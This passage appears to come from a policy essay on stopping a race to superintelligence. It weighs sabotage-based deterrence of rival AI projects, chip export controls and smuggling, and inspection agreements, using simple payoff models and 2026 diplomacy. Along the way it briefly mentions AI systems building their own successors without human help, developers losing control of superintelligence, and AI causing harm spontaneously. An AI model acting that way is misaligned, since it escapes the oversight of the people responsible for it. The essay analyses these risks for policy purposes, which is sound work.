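Even a government with good spies would have to decide what to look for. Nuclear deterrence has an unmistakable trigger, because a missile launch is a single, visible event. Wildeford and Delaney argue that AI development has no such trigger and invites "salami slicing", in which a state advances in steps that are each too small to justify a response.

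Hendrycks and Khoja answer that they have named a red line, the intelligence recursion. They write that sabotage would clearly be justified if a huge fleet of AI systems in a rival state were engineering its own successors without human help. They also deny that deterrence needs precise lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the power grid to test them. Law also works with undefined terms such as "reasonable". If governments still misunderstood each other, the rival would learn from an early act of mild sabotage that it had crossed a line.

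These comparisons are weaker than they look. A national blackout is public, whatever the exact threshold for retaliation, whereas the automation of research happens gradually inside companies. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, write that AI coding agents already play a crucial role in AI engineering. It is unclear how much of the work people still do, and there may be no particular week in which they stop doing any. Courts decide what "reasonable" means and both parties have to accept the ruling, but Washington and Beijing have no such court.

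Drawing the line at full automation may also be too late. David Abecassis, one of the drafters of MIRI's treaty, thinks a recursion could take days or weeks, which would leave rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that governments could use inspections to enforce earlier lines with a wider margin of safety. That would help, but the later, safer form of MAIM would then depend on the intrusive access that its early form was supposed to do without.

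### How much time sabotage buys

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage would set a project back very far. The owner can rebuild a destroyed data centre or move the training elsewhere, and models trained across many sites have no single point to attack. MIRI adds that developers track a model's performance closely during training and can go back to an earlier saved version if they notice that somebody has corrupted it. Attacks on hardware have trouble reaching enough of it. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have affected.

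MIRI's essay also reports on two tabletop exercises, in which people play out a crisis in the roles of governments and companies. The American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret, and both projects slowed but continued. The essay reports that espionage, cyberattacks and even air strikes had not halted development in any game its author had seen so far. Such games are weak evidence because they reflect what their designers and players already believe, but the results match the calculation above, in which sabotage is worthwhile but does not deter.

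In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (March 2025), Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND raised a related problem. A government loses its AI programme whether it gives in to the threat or ignores it and is attacked, so it may as well take the chance that the attack fails.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop superintelligence. They want it to hold for some years, until states can move to a system that is easier to verify. A rival determined to continue would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow its research. Its refusal to negotiate or admit inspectors would also reveal its intentions, and other governments could use that to justify stronger measures.

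The value of a delay depends on which danger the attacker fears. A state that is six months behind and sets its rival back by six months has closed the gap, which may be all it wanted. The paper's defender, replying to Wildeford and Delaney, reasons this way and counts stealing a rival's weights as a form of maiming because it also narrows the gap. But if the danger is that any developer might lose control of a superintelligence, closing the gap achieves little, and theft makes matters worse by giving a second government the same hazardous system. MAIM is therefore better suited to preserving a balance of power than to preventing a capability from being developed.

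### The risk of war

The RAND essay's most serious objection is that the threat of sabotage could cause the war it is meant to prevent. Mazarr restates the argument in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. The United States and China each have hundreds of AI-related targets, which the other could not hit without nuclear weapons, so the threat to destroy a whole programme isn't credible. Each would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, looking for a threshold that nobody could define, and the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr thinks the Cold War was stable because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first.

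The target can also threaten to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A Chinese government considering sabotage would have to weigh that risk, and might rather risk American domination than nuclear war. In the earlier example, if retaliation raised the expected cost of an attack from 30 to 60, the attack would be a bad idea even with a 50% chance of success.

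Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the aggressor is the state pursuing total dominance through superintelligence, and that sabotage by its rivals is self-defence. They expect diplomatic norms to change as governments come to understand the stakes. They also warn that states with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might choose outright war if they lost hope of disrupting or stealing a rival's models. They believe limited sabotage under understood rules would be safer.

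Some people who oppose the race also support deterrence. *Against racing to AGI* favours it partly because a race makes each side go faster, while mutual deterrence slows both down. That is a sound reason to prefer MAIM to an unrestrained race, but not to an agreement that slows both sides without threats.

Another part of the reply creates a difficulty for MAIM's design. Wildeford and Delaney objected that it may be hard to tell who was behind an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this doesn't matter, since the prospect of losing the project deters a developer whoever the saboteur may be. That may be true of a single act of sabotage, but the lower rungs of MAIM's escalation ladder are meant as warnings, and the rival has to know who sent them and why. If OpenAI's next training run failed mysteriously and the American government mistook the sabotage for a software fault, it would not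 know that it had been warned to back down.

Secret sabotage also makes Fearon's other cause of war more likely. Rendall and colleagues point out that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that cyberattacks had already compromised its systems. It would overestimate its strength while its rival knew about the damage, so both might expect to win. Even without sabotage, governments can easily disagree about who is ahead, because AI is much harder to count than aircraft or missiles.

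The way Hendrycks and Schmidt presented the idea to Americans may have made mutual confidence harder to achieve. TIME printed their description of MAIM as a framework designed, among other things, to maintain strategic advantage and restrict rivals' ambitions. A Chinese official who read this could reasonably wonder whether the United States meant to accept the same restrictions.

### What MIRI would change

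MIRI tests MAIM against seven conditions for deterrence, drawing on earlier work by Mazarr. The rival must be unable to reach the forbidden goal without crossing the red line. The deterring state must be able to monitor that line and communicate it clearly, and must be able and willing to carry out its threat. The threatened harm must outweigh what the rival hopes to gain, and the rival must take such harms and gains into account when it decides what to do.

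According to the essay, the red lines are the greatest weakness. It proposes moving them much earlier, from automated research to the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of large amounts of computing in data centres. Outsiders can watch these more easily and would have longer to act. But the world would give up some of the benefits of advanced AI, because the threat would stop development well short of anything dangerous.

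MIRI also argues that if sabotage can only delay a project, a deterring state would have to threaten things unrelated to AI. That would shift deterrence from denying the rival its goal to punishing it for trying. Punishment carries a greater risk of escalation, so MIRI suggests combining threats with inducements, such as a credible promise to share the benefits of AI.

Earlier red lines would make MAIM more workable, but they would also bring it close to the treaty that MIRI published seven months later. Someone would have to decide which data centres were too large, and the United States, which has the most computing capacity, would have the most to give up. Washington seems unlikely to accept such a limit because of a Chinese threat of sabotage, without an agreement that bound both countries. MIRI also asks why states had so far gone no further than export controls if they have such strong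 reasons to sabotage each other's AI projects.

### Reassurance and resilience

Several writers in 2026 looked for ways to avoid a preventive war without threatening sabotage. Patell and Guest start from the commitment problem and ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A public promise would be credible only if even an aggressive American government would lose more by breaking it than it could gain from domination. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and foreign governments might no longer be able to. Patell and Guest therefore also consider "foreclosure guarantees", steps that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to threaten its rivals' survival. Some of these depend on technology that nobody has developed.

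They are more hopeful about a rival that is unsure of the threat. It may doubt that AI can deliver a decisive advantage, that the United States is about to obtain one, or that Washington would use it to destroy other states. If the rival gives each of these a 50% chance, given the ones before, the chance of all three is one in eight. The loss of 100 in the earlier example becomes an expected loss of 12.5. An attack that works half the time then prevents an expected loss of about 6, but the rival loses 30 by attacking. Reassurance might then need to lower the rival's fears only slightly, or not at all.

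Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, but his strategy relies mainly on resilience. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, at different speeds in different fields, so that neither power can gain complete control at any single moment. In early 2026 he wrote that the nearer danger was a series of separate incidents, some involving AI systems that caused harm spontaneously, and that the first might come within months. The July break-in at Hugging Face was close to what he described, but it doesn't show that he is right about a gradual transition, since a sudden one could still follow.

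*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes deterring conflict by making the AI industry better able to survive attack. Mazarr's measures include hiding, dispersing and hardening facilities, and building spare capacity. In the earlier example, these steps reduce an attacker's chance of success from a half to one in five. The RAND writers consider this a success because a sensible government won't launch an attack that isn't worthwhile, but for Hendrycks and his co-authors it removes the threat that was holding the rival back.

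Mueller observes in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues that a state cannot maximise both protection, to discourage attack, and vulnerability, to reassure a rival. Resilience probably makes war less likely, especially if AI progress is gradual. But it leaves the rival free to keep building, so a government that fears the capability itself more than the state that owns it would still need another way to stop its development.

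## Cutting off chips and equipment

Governments can also hold back a rival's AI projects by blocking sales of the chips those projects need. Supporters think this can work because a few firms, nearly all in the United States and allied countries, make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them. If the governments of those countries act together, they can restrict a capability without attacking anyone. They don't need a UN mandate either, because states decide for themselves what they export.

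Cutting off chips and equipment is the one form of coalition action that states have already tried on AI, so some of the evidence about it is direct. But the United States, which leads the effort, has a narrower aim than preventing dangerous capabilities. According to the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, the rules of 2022 and 2023 restrict China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make chips critical for military advantage. They don't limit what American companies may build. The controls can therefore show whether outsiders can keep chips from a determined state, but they provide little evidence about whether anyone could prevent a hazardous capability from being developed at all.

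### How an AI chip is made

A company such as Nvidia designs the chip and pays others to make it. The first step is lithography, in which a machine projects the circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use it. Older deep ultraviolet machines print coarser patterns. A factory can print finer patterns with these machines by exposing each layer several times, but this costs more and spoils more chips.

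During fabrication, the wafer goes through lithography dozens of times. Between exposures, other machines add thin layers of material and etch parts of them away. American and Japanese firms, including Tokyo Electron, make many of these machines, and TSMC in Taiwan runs the leading factories.

The processor also needs data fast enough to avoid sitting idle, so AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung and the American company Micron have long dominated this market. In the last step, assembly, a specialist plant mounts the processor and memory together and tests the result.

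A coalition can intervene at any of these steps, but some interventions take effect sooner than others. A ban on chips limits new data centres fairly quickly, although chips already delivered keep working for years. A ban on chipmaking machines mainly limits the chips a country can make later. Machines already installed also keep running, but they need spare parts and visits from the maker's engineers, so a ban on servicing affects them too.

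### The rules since 2022

On 7 October 2022 the United States began requiring licences to sell advanced AI chips and much chipmaking equipment to China. The rule restricted chips based partly on how fast they could exchange data with each other, and Nvidia responded with versions for the Chinese market that exchanged data more slowly. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), the United States replaced that test a year later with one based on performance density, roughly a chip's computing power for its size. It also extended licensing to 43 countries to cover goods routed to China through other countries.

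Japan and the Netherlands joined the United States in restricting chipmaking equipment in 2023. Japan restricted 23 types from July, and the Netherlands required licences for ASML's more advanced deep ultraviolet machines from September. American controls would have been much weaker without this coalition.

In December 2024 the United States added high-bandwidth memory and more equipment to its export controls and claimed authority over more goods made abroad, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). A January 2025 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), set out checks for chip factories and assembly plants.

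American policy then became less steady. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, also from January 2025, would have required licences for AI chips worldwide and controlled the weights of advanced models. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) reports that the Trump administration decided in May 2025 not to enforce it. K&L Gates' *White House Announces One-Year Suspension Of BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025) reports that in November, as part of trade negotiations with China, the administration suspended for a year a separate rule on companies owned by blacklisted firms. Trading away controls for economic concessions makes it harder for a government to persuade others that the controls address a grave danger.

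The largest reversal concerned Nvidia's H200, a chip one generation behind the company's best. President Trump said in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers. A January rule then capped shipments to China at half the number sold for use in the United States and required testing on American soil, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Washington would also collect a 25 percent tariff on the chips bound for China.

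China then discouraged some purchases itself. By May 2026, the United States had allowed ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, but *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (Engadget, 2026) reports that they held back after guidance from Beijing. The Chinese government wanted them to use domestic chips and reportedly worried about hidden vulnerabilities in the American ones. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips in the quarter to 25 October, while about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland. According to Financial Express, Nvidia said in November that it had stopped these shipments, but gave no reason.

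### Renting and smuggling

Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips could rent them abroad. New data centres in Malaysia, Singapore and neighbouring countries held large numbers of Nvidia chips, which customers in China used over the internet. This appeared to be legal, but American officials now say the rules have prohibited it since 2023, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

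The rule of 16 November 2026 addresses renting directly. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that exporters need a licence if they know that chips are going to a data centre that gives a Chinese-headquartered company more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. On Scher and colleagues' assumption about chip speed, that many chips would reach their treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in about 15 days. The American rule, which is meant to hold back a competitor, therefore allows training runs that the treaty would forbid.

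Even so, the rule appears to matter. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* reports that Martin Lau, the president of the Chinese technology company Tencent, said it "sets everyone back in China". Lau has an interest in getting the rule relaxed, but he probably wouldn't risk worrying investors with such a statement if it weren't at least partly true.

Smuggling is harder to measure. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The office of Senator Mike Rounds cites reports of at least eight Chinese networks with transactions above $100 million each. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* describes his bill to pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines.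 The Indian Express also reports on a study of the published weights of leading Chinese models, which found numerical patterns suggesting that developers had trained them on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States has never allowed into China. If the study is right, the controls failed to keep Chinese developers from using these chips, though the patterns don't show whether the chips were smuggled or rented in Malaysia.

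Chips that report their own location would make diversion easier to notice. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the verification software already covers more than 100,000 chips, but that is only a sixth of the number of H200s waiting in Hong Kong. Nvidia hasn't said what happens to a provider that refuses. The Chip Security Act would make location checks a legal duty. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that by early December congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, along with an act giving Congress more say over exports and another on chipmaking equipment. None of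 the three had become law by then.

### Delay and prevention

According to figures in The Korea Times, China had about 15 percent of the world's AI computing capacity and the United States had 75 percent. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found the same shares in 2025, but its data covered only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity. Counting capacity by location also leaves out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

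The gap between Chinese and American models is much narrower than the gap in chips. In January 2026 Epoch estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months.

A large shortage of chips may produce only a modest delay. Suppose the computing power behind the leading models grows fourfold every year, and controls keep a rival at one fifth of the leader's level. The rival then reaches each level log 5 / log 4 years after the leader, which is about 14 months. If the coalition tightens its controls until the rival has only one twentieth, the delay grows to about 26 months, but the rival still reaches every level eventually. To prevent a capability altogether, the coalition would have to keep the rival's computing power below the amount that capability requires indefinitely, even as better training methods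 reduced that amount.

The real gap is seven months, half the 14 in the example. Chinese developers may train more efficiently, learn from American models, or have more chips than the figures show. National shares are also a poor guide to the size of the largest single training run. The controls were also looser for much of the period than they look in hindsight. DeepSeek trained V3, the model that Scher and colleagues use as a benchmark, on the slower-connecting chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the first rule.

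It is very hard to say how much of China's lag the controls caused. American companies were already ahead in 2022 and have far more money, and nobody knows what China would have built with unlimited access to Nvidia's chips. The controls may also affect more than the quality of the best models. A developer short of chips might match a rival's model but be unable to serve as many customers or run as many experiments.

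Denial looks more promising against weaker targets. *Superintelligence Strategy* compares AI chips to uranium and proposes keeping them from terrorist groups and small pariah states, which, unlike China, have no prospect of building their own chip industry.

### Does denial create its own substitutes?

Critics say that China is learning to do without American chips because of the controls. Tom's Hardware reports in *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* that Chinese firms worked harder on their own processors after 2022, and that Huawei's Ascend 910C is now good enough for many uses, though still slower than Nvidia's best. American officials seem to have accepted part of this argument when they allowed H200 exports, hoping that Chinese companies would stay dependent on the chip. Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, warns that cutting off chipmaking machines would likewise push Chinese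 firms to build their own faster.

The United States offered China the H200, a better chip than Chinese companies could make, and Beijing told its companies to hold back from buying it. Beijing evidently wanted independence from American suppliers whether or not they were willing to sell. Critics of the controls can answer that four years of restrictions had caused this distrust. That is probably also true, but in that case selling chips again won't remove it.

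Supporters of denial can also point out that Huawei needs machines to make its chips, which is an argument for concentrating on equipment, where China has further to go. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026), describes widespread Chinese efforts to exploit gaps in the current rules.

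The case for denying China chips and equipment depends heavily on when AI becomes dangerous. If the next three years are the critical ones, denial is worthwhile even if it leads China to build a mature lithography industry in ten years. But if a coalition has to restrict AI for decades, which MIRI thinks possible, it will need the same chokepoints later, and denial may have eliminated them.

### Keeping the suppliers together

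The closest precedent is the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, through which Western governments restricted sales to the Soviet bloc and China from 1949 to 1994. Its members eventually included Japan, Australia and most of NATO. They met in Paris to set lists of forbidden goods by unanimous agreement, and each enforced the lists under its own law. No treaty bound them, but they feared the Soviet Union, and most depended on American protection. In the early years many also needed American money, and a US law of 1951 threatened to end aid to countries that sold strategic goods to the Soviet bloc or China.

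Restricted goods got through CoCom's controls throughout its existence. Members approved exceptions for profitable sales, traders moved goods through neutral countries, and Soviet agents bought or stole what they couldn't import. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union equipment that could make quieter submarine propellers, and the sales became public only in 1987. CoCom didn't prevent the Soviet Union from testing a hydrogen bomb in 1953. The Soviet Union did fall far behind in computing, but central planning might have caused much of that anyway.

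The chip coalition's task is easier than CoCom's in one respect, because it has to watch a few products rather than thousands. But its members have more to lose. China provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025, whereas the Soviet Union was a minor customer for most Western companies. The members also disagree about the threat. Freedom Bunker's *America's China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant* (2026) quotes the Center for European Policy Analysis, which argues that Europe's main security problem is Russia.

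The Match Act, the equipment bill before Congress, would pressure allies to adopt American limits on selling and servicing chipmaking machines. They would have 150 days to comply before the United States applied its own rules to their companies. The Dutch foreign ministry called such measures "unacceptable between partners", and Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, complained that Washington wanted to stop European machines while letting some American chips through.

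In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to control its allies' exports by forbidding European firms to supply a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment based on American technology. Britain and France told their companies to deliver anyway, and the administration lifted the ban within five months. The United States may have more leverage today because ASML's machines contain American parts, but a coalition held together by one member's threats is unlikely to do more than that member can force it to do.

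Pax Silica, a group the United States launched in December 2025, relies more on persuasion. It aims to secure the supply of minerals, energy, chips and data centres for AI, and it grew from seven signatories to 25 by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). China can also restrict key supplies, which gives countries a reason to join. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that China's suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November.

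So far, Pax Silica is not a new CoCom. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of it, says governments should not approach AI mainly through restriction (The National, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*, 2026). On 15 November ten participants signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technology (text in Tulsa Today, *Secure Foundations*, 2026). They promised working groups and cooperation on enforcement, but the declaration contains no common list of forbidden goods. Neither the Netherlands nor Taiwan signed it. Singapore signed, and the next day the United States put the country on a list of five that need a licence for advanced chips because of the risk of diversion.

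None of these arrangements restricts American developers. In *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Alex Amadori, Andrea Miotti and two colleagues propose that countries other than the two superpowers form a coalition and agree not to build ASI. Members would use trade restrictions to bring other countries in and to put pressure on anyone still trying to build it, including the United States.

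Nvidia depends on factories in Taiwan, machines from the Netherlands and Japan, and memory from South Korea, so a joint embargo by these countries would stop most of its production. But American companies would keep the chips they already had, which might be enough to finish the project the embargo was meant to stop. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea also rely on the United States for their defence, so to join an embargo they would have to fear ASI more than losing that protection. The Dutch government already restricts ASML's exports to China but has resisted American pressure to go further, and refusing to supply the United States would be a much bigger step.

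## Agreement and inspection without the threat of force

Governments could also agree on limits without threatening to attack anyone who refuses them. Supporters want common safety standards, inspectors to check compliance, and channels for governments to warn each other in a crisis. They know that a state could cheat, but they think few governments would want to if they understood how dangerous a race to ASI would be even for the winner.

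They also argue against threats on practical grounds. Inspectors who learn where a country keeps its largest data centres also learn which sites could be bombed. A government that expects air strikes has a reason to hide those sites, so a treaty that permits strikes may get less honest declarations than one that doesn't.

### Why winning the race might not be worth it

In 2024 a commission advising the US Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop human-level AI before China. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that such a race would defeat its own purpose. The paper grants supporters of the race two assumptions: ASI would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and governments know this and care above all about survival. It then argues that these assumptions make racing extremely dangerous, for three reasons.

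The first is war, because a rival might attack the project before it succeeded, as *Superintelligence Strategy*, which introduced MAIM, also predicts. The United States could avoid this if its rivals hadn't noticed how important ASI was, but then there would be no race to win. It could try to hide the project, but the size of the data centres would make that hard. Or its rivals might hold off because they expected to win, but then the race would be so close that anyone who slowed down for safety would risk losing.

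The second is losing control of the ASI. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely this is, but they argue that it is more likely if ASI gives a decisive advantage, because such an advantage probably requires AI to improve very quickly. If it improved slowly, rivals would have time to catch up or interfere. Rapid improvement would leave developers little time to work out how to control each new system.

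The third is concentrated power at home. The few people in charge of an ASI that could defeat China's army would have a similar advantage over other Americans, which would make a coup much easier. An American victory could therefore end the liberal democracy that the race was meant to protect.

These arguments should worry anyone who wants to race for military dominance. They are weaker against a government that expects AI to bring large but ordinary gains, or a company that wants to sell a better product. Katzke and Futerman accept that the United States can pursue a general lead in technology without racing to ASI. But companies might reach ASI by making one commercial model after another, without any government deciding to race.

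### How much trust restraint requires

If both sides would be better off without a race, it might still happen. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and both end up worse off. Katzke and Futerman think ASI is a trust dilemma instead, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. Some invented payoffs show the difference:

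| A state's choice | If the other holds back | If the other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 1 |

Each side does better by matching the other, whether the other holds back (scoring 4 rather than 3) or races (scoring 1 rather than 0). Mutual restraint and a mutual race can therefore both last, because neither side gains by changing course alone.

A state's best choice depends on the probability, *p*, that the other side will hold back. Holding back is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, so holding back is better when *p* is above one half.

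Katzke and Futerman use a larger gap, with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for racing together and 0 for holding back alone. (Their table gives the 2 to the state that holds back, but their argument works only if the racer gets it.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the other will. They conclude that inspections could be good enough even if they were far from perfect. Two governments that each knew the other was rational might need inspections mainly to establish trust at the start.

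They also give a less encouraging example, in which an American government is about to develop ASI and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. The government sees a 20 percent chance that China will build ASI if the United States holds back, and it considers that just as bad as losing control, so it goes ahead. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 percent sure that China would too.

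The trust required can thus range from 11 to 90 percent, depending mostly on how dangerous leaders think their own project is. Leaders confident in their own engineers will need near-certainty about the other side, and inspections would have to be very good to provide it.

### What inspectors would have to see

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work Katzke and Futerman draw on, argue that arms control is rare, even though arms races are expensive, because it is hard to let inspectors see enough to know that a state is complying without also showing them how to defeat it. According to Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, this is easiest when military and civilian uses of a technology look different and the technology isn't spread throughout the economy and armed forces.

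AI in general fails both tests, but Katzke and Futerman think an ASI project would pass them, because it would need the very largest data centres and no economy can depend on a system that doesn't exist yet. States could also keep these data centres separate from the computers that run military AI, so that inspectors would learn fewer secrets. They concede that inspection would become harder if developers learned to train ASI across many sites or with much less computing power.

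The first test looks harder to pass than they suggest. The largest data centres also train the models that companies sell to the public, and an inspector might not be able to tell whether the next commercial model would be the dangerous one. MIRI's limit on all training runs would avoid this problem, but only by restricting commercial AI too.

Cold War arms control is some evidence that inspection can work without the threat of force. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles and inspected each other's sites. Neither threatened to bomb the other's factories over a violation. The remedy was to leave the treaty, as the United States did in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a forbidden missile.

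The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union greatly expanded its secret weapons programme after joining. Ken Alibek, who helped run the programme, later said he had believed that the Americans were cheating too. A trust dilemma goes wrong in this way when a government that might have held back decides to race because it can't see that the other side has stopped.

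The comparison with missiles is limited. Russia's forbidden missile left America's nuclear forces intact, so Washington could take years to respond. If ASI gave its owner a decisive advantage, discovering a secret project late could be as bad as never discovering it.

### A leader who would rather win

Suppose one leader believes that winning alone is worth 5 instead of 3. Racing is then worth 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*, which is always one more than the 4*p* from holding back. This leader will therefore race even if certain that the other side will hold back.

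Those who want enforcement object that one such actor is enough to ruin the agreement. The more states that can build ASI, the more likely it is that at least one will. If seven other states could build it, and each independently had a 90 percent chance of holding back, the chance that all seven would hold back is only 48 percent. That is below the 50 percent needed in the first example, so even a state that preferred restraint would race.

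Inspection is a partial answer. Suppose the other side keeps to the agreement but will restart its project if it catches the leader cheating. If inspectors discover the cheating early enough, the leader gets 1, the payoff for racing together. If they don't, the leader gets 5. With a chance *d* of early discovery, the leader's expected payoff from cheating is 5 − 4*d*, which is less than the 4 from mutual restraint when *d* is above one quarter. Fairly modest inspections would therefore deter this leader without any threat of an attack.

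They wouldn't deter everyone. A leader who valued winning at 20 would cheat unless the chance of early discovery was above 84 percent. The punishment for cheating is to resume the race that the agreement was meant to prevent, so the other side must also be able to catch up after it restarts. The United States or China might manage that, but Norway couldn't.

In response to Yudkowsky's proposal to bomb rogue data centres, Katzke and Futerman argue that enforcement would probably be unnecessary, partly because fear of war "may be enforcement enough". The agreement they propose leaves out the threat of force, but it still relies on governments believing that rivals might attack an ASI project. If the United States and China promised not to attack each other's AI programmes, as Mazarr proposes, and each believed the other, a government that cheated would have less to fear.

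The case for agreement without force is therefore strongest when a few states can build ASI, fear losing control of it and can watch each other closely. It is weakest when a state is determined to refuse, though an embargo might still stop a state that can't make its own chips.

### What governments agreed in 2026

Governments took three steps towards shared rules in the autumn of 2026. None of them created a power to intervene in another country.

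**The Call for Control.** On 21 September Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. It launched with 22 signatories, from 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, so the counts of 21 or 22 countries in some newspapers are too high. Besides Finland and Norway, the countries were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

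The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before they release a model, and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore creating an institution that would set standards, help with verification and call states together when AI crossed certain thresholds. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

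The text isn't binding and doesn't set the thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out. It also doesn't ask anyone to stop or slow their research. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were absent, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026).

Some critics wanted tougher action at home. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch, said a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on. He argued in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that the EU and the United States could already enforce existing laws, including those against hacking, and threaten executives with prison. This would not require military force, but it would only work where the government was willing to act against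 its own companies.

The United States and China, the two most important absentees from the Call, were negotiating separately. The Jakarta Post reports that their officials discussed a channel for AI concerns the day before the Call's launch, and Trump and Xi agreed at their summit in Washington later that week to set one up. No company or other government is a party to it. Analysts in The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026) thought the channel might matter more than the trade deals.

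The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without defining it. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, gave the most specific account. He said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI shouldn't carry out major military actions autonomously. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua described Xi's position more generally, as cooperation to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes both accounts.

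This goes further than the agreement between Biden and Xi in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But a rule about how armies use AI doesn't limit what laboratories build, and an outsider would find it very hard to check whether a human had really made a decision. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit* reports that Trump also told the Asia-Pacific leaders meeting in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The summit would have given a Chinese official little reason to think American restraint more likely.

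The channel may still be useful in an emergency. After a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, the two governments could at least talk before either retaliated, even if neither could prove that it hadn't ordered the attack.

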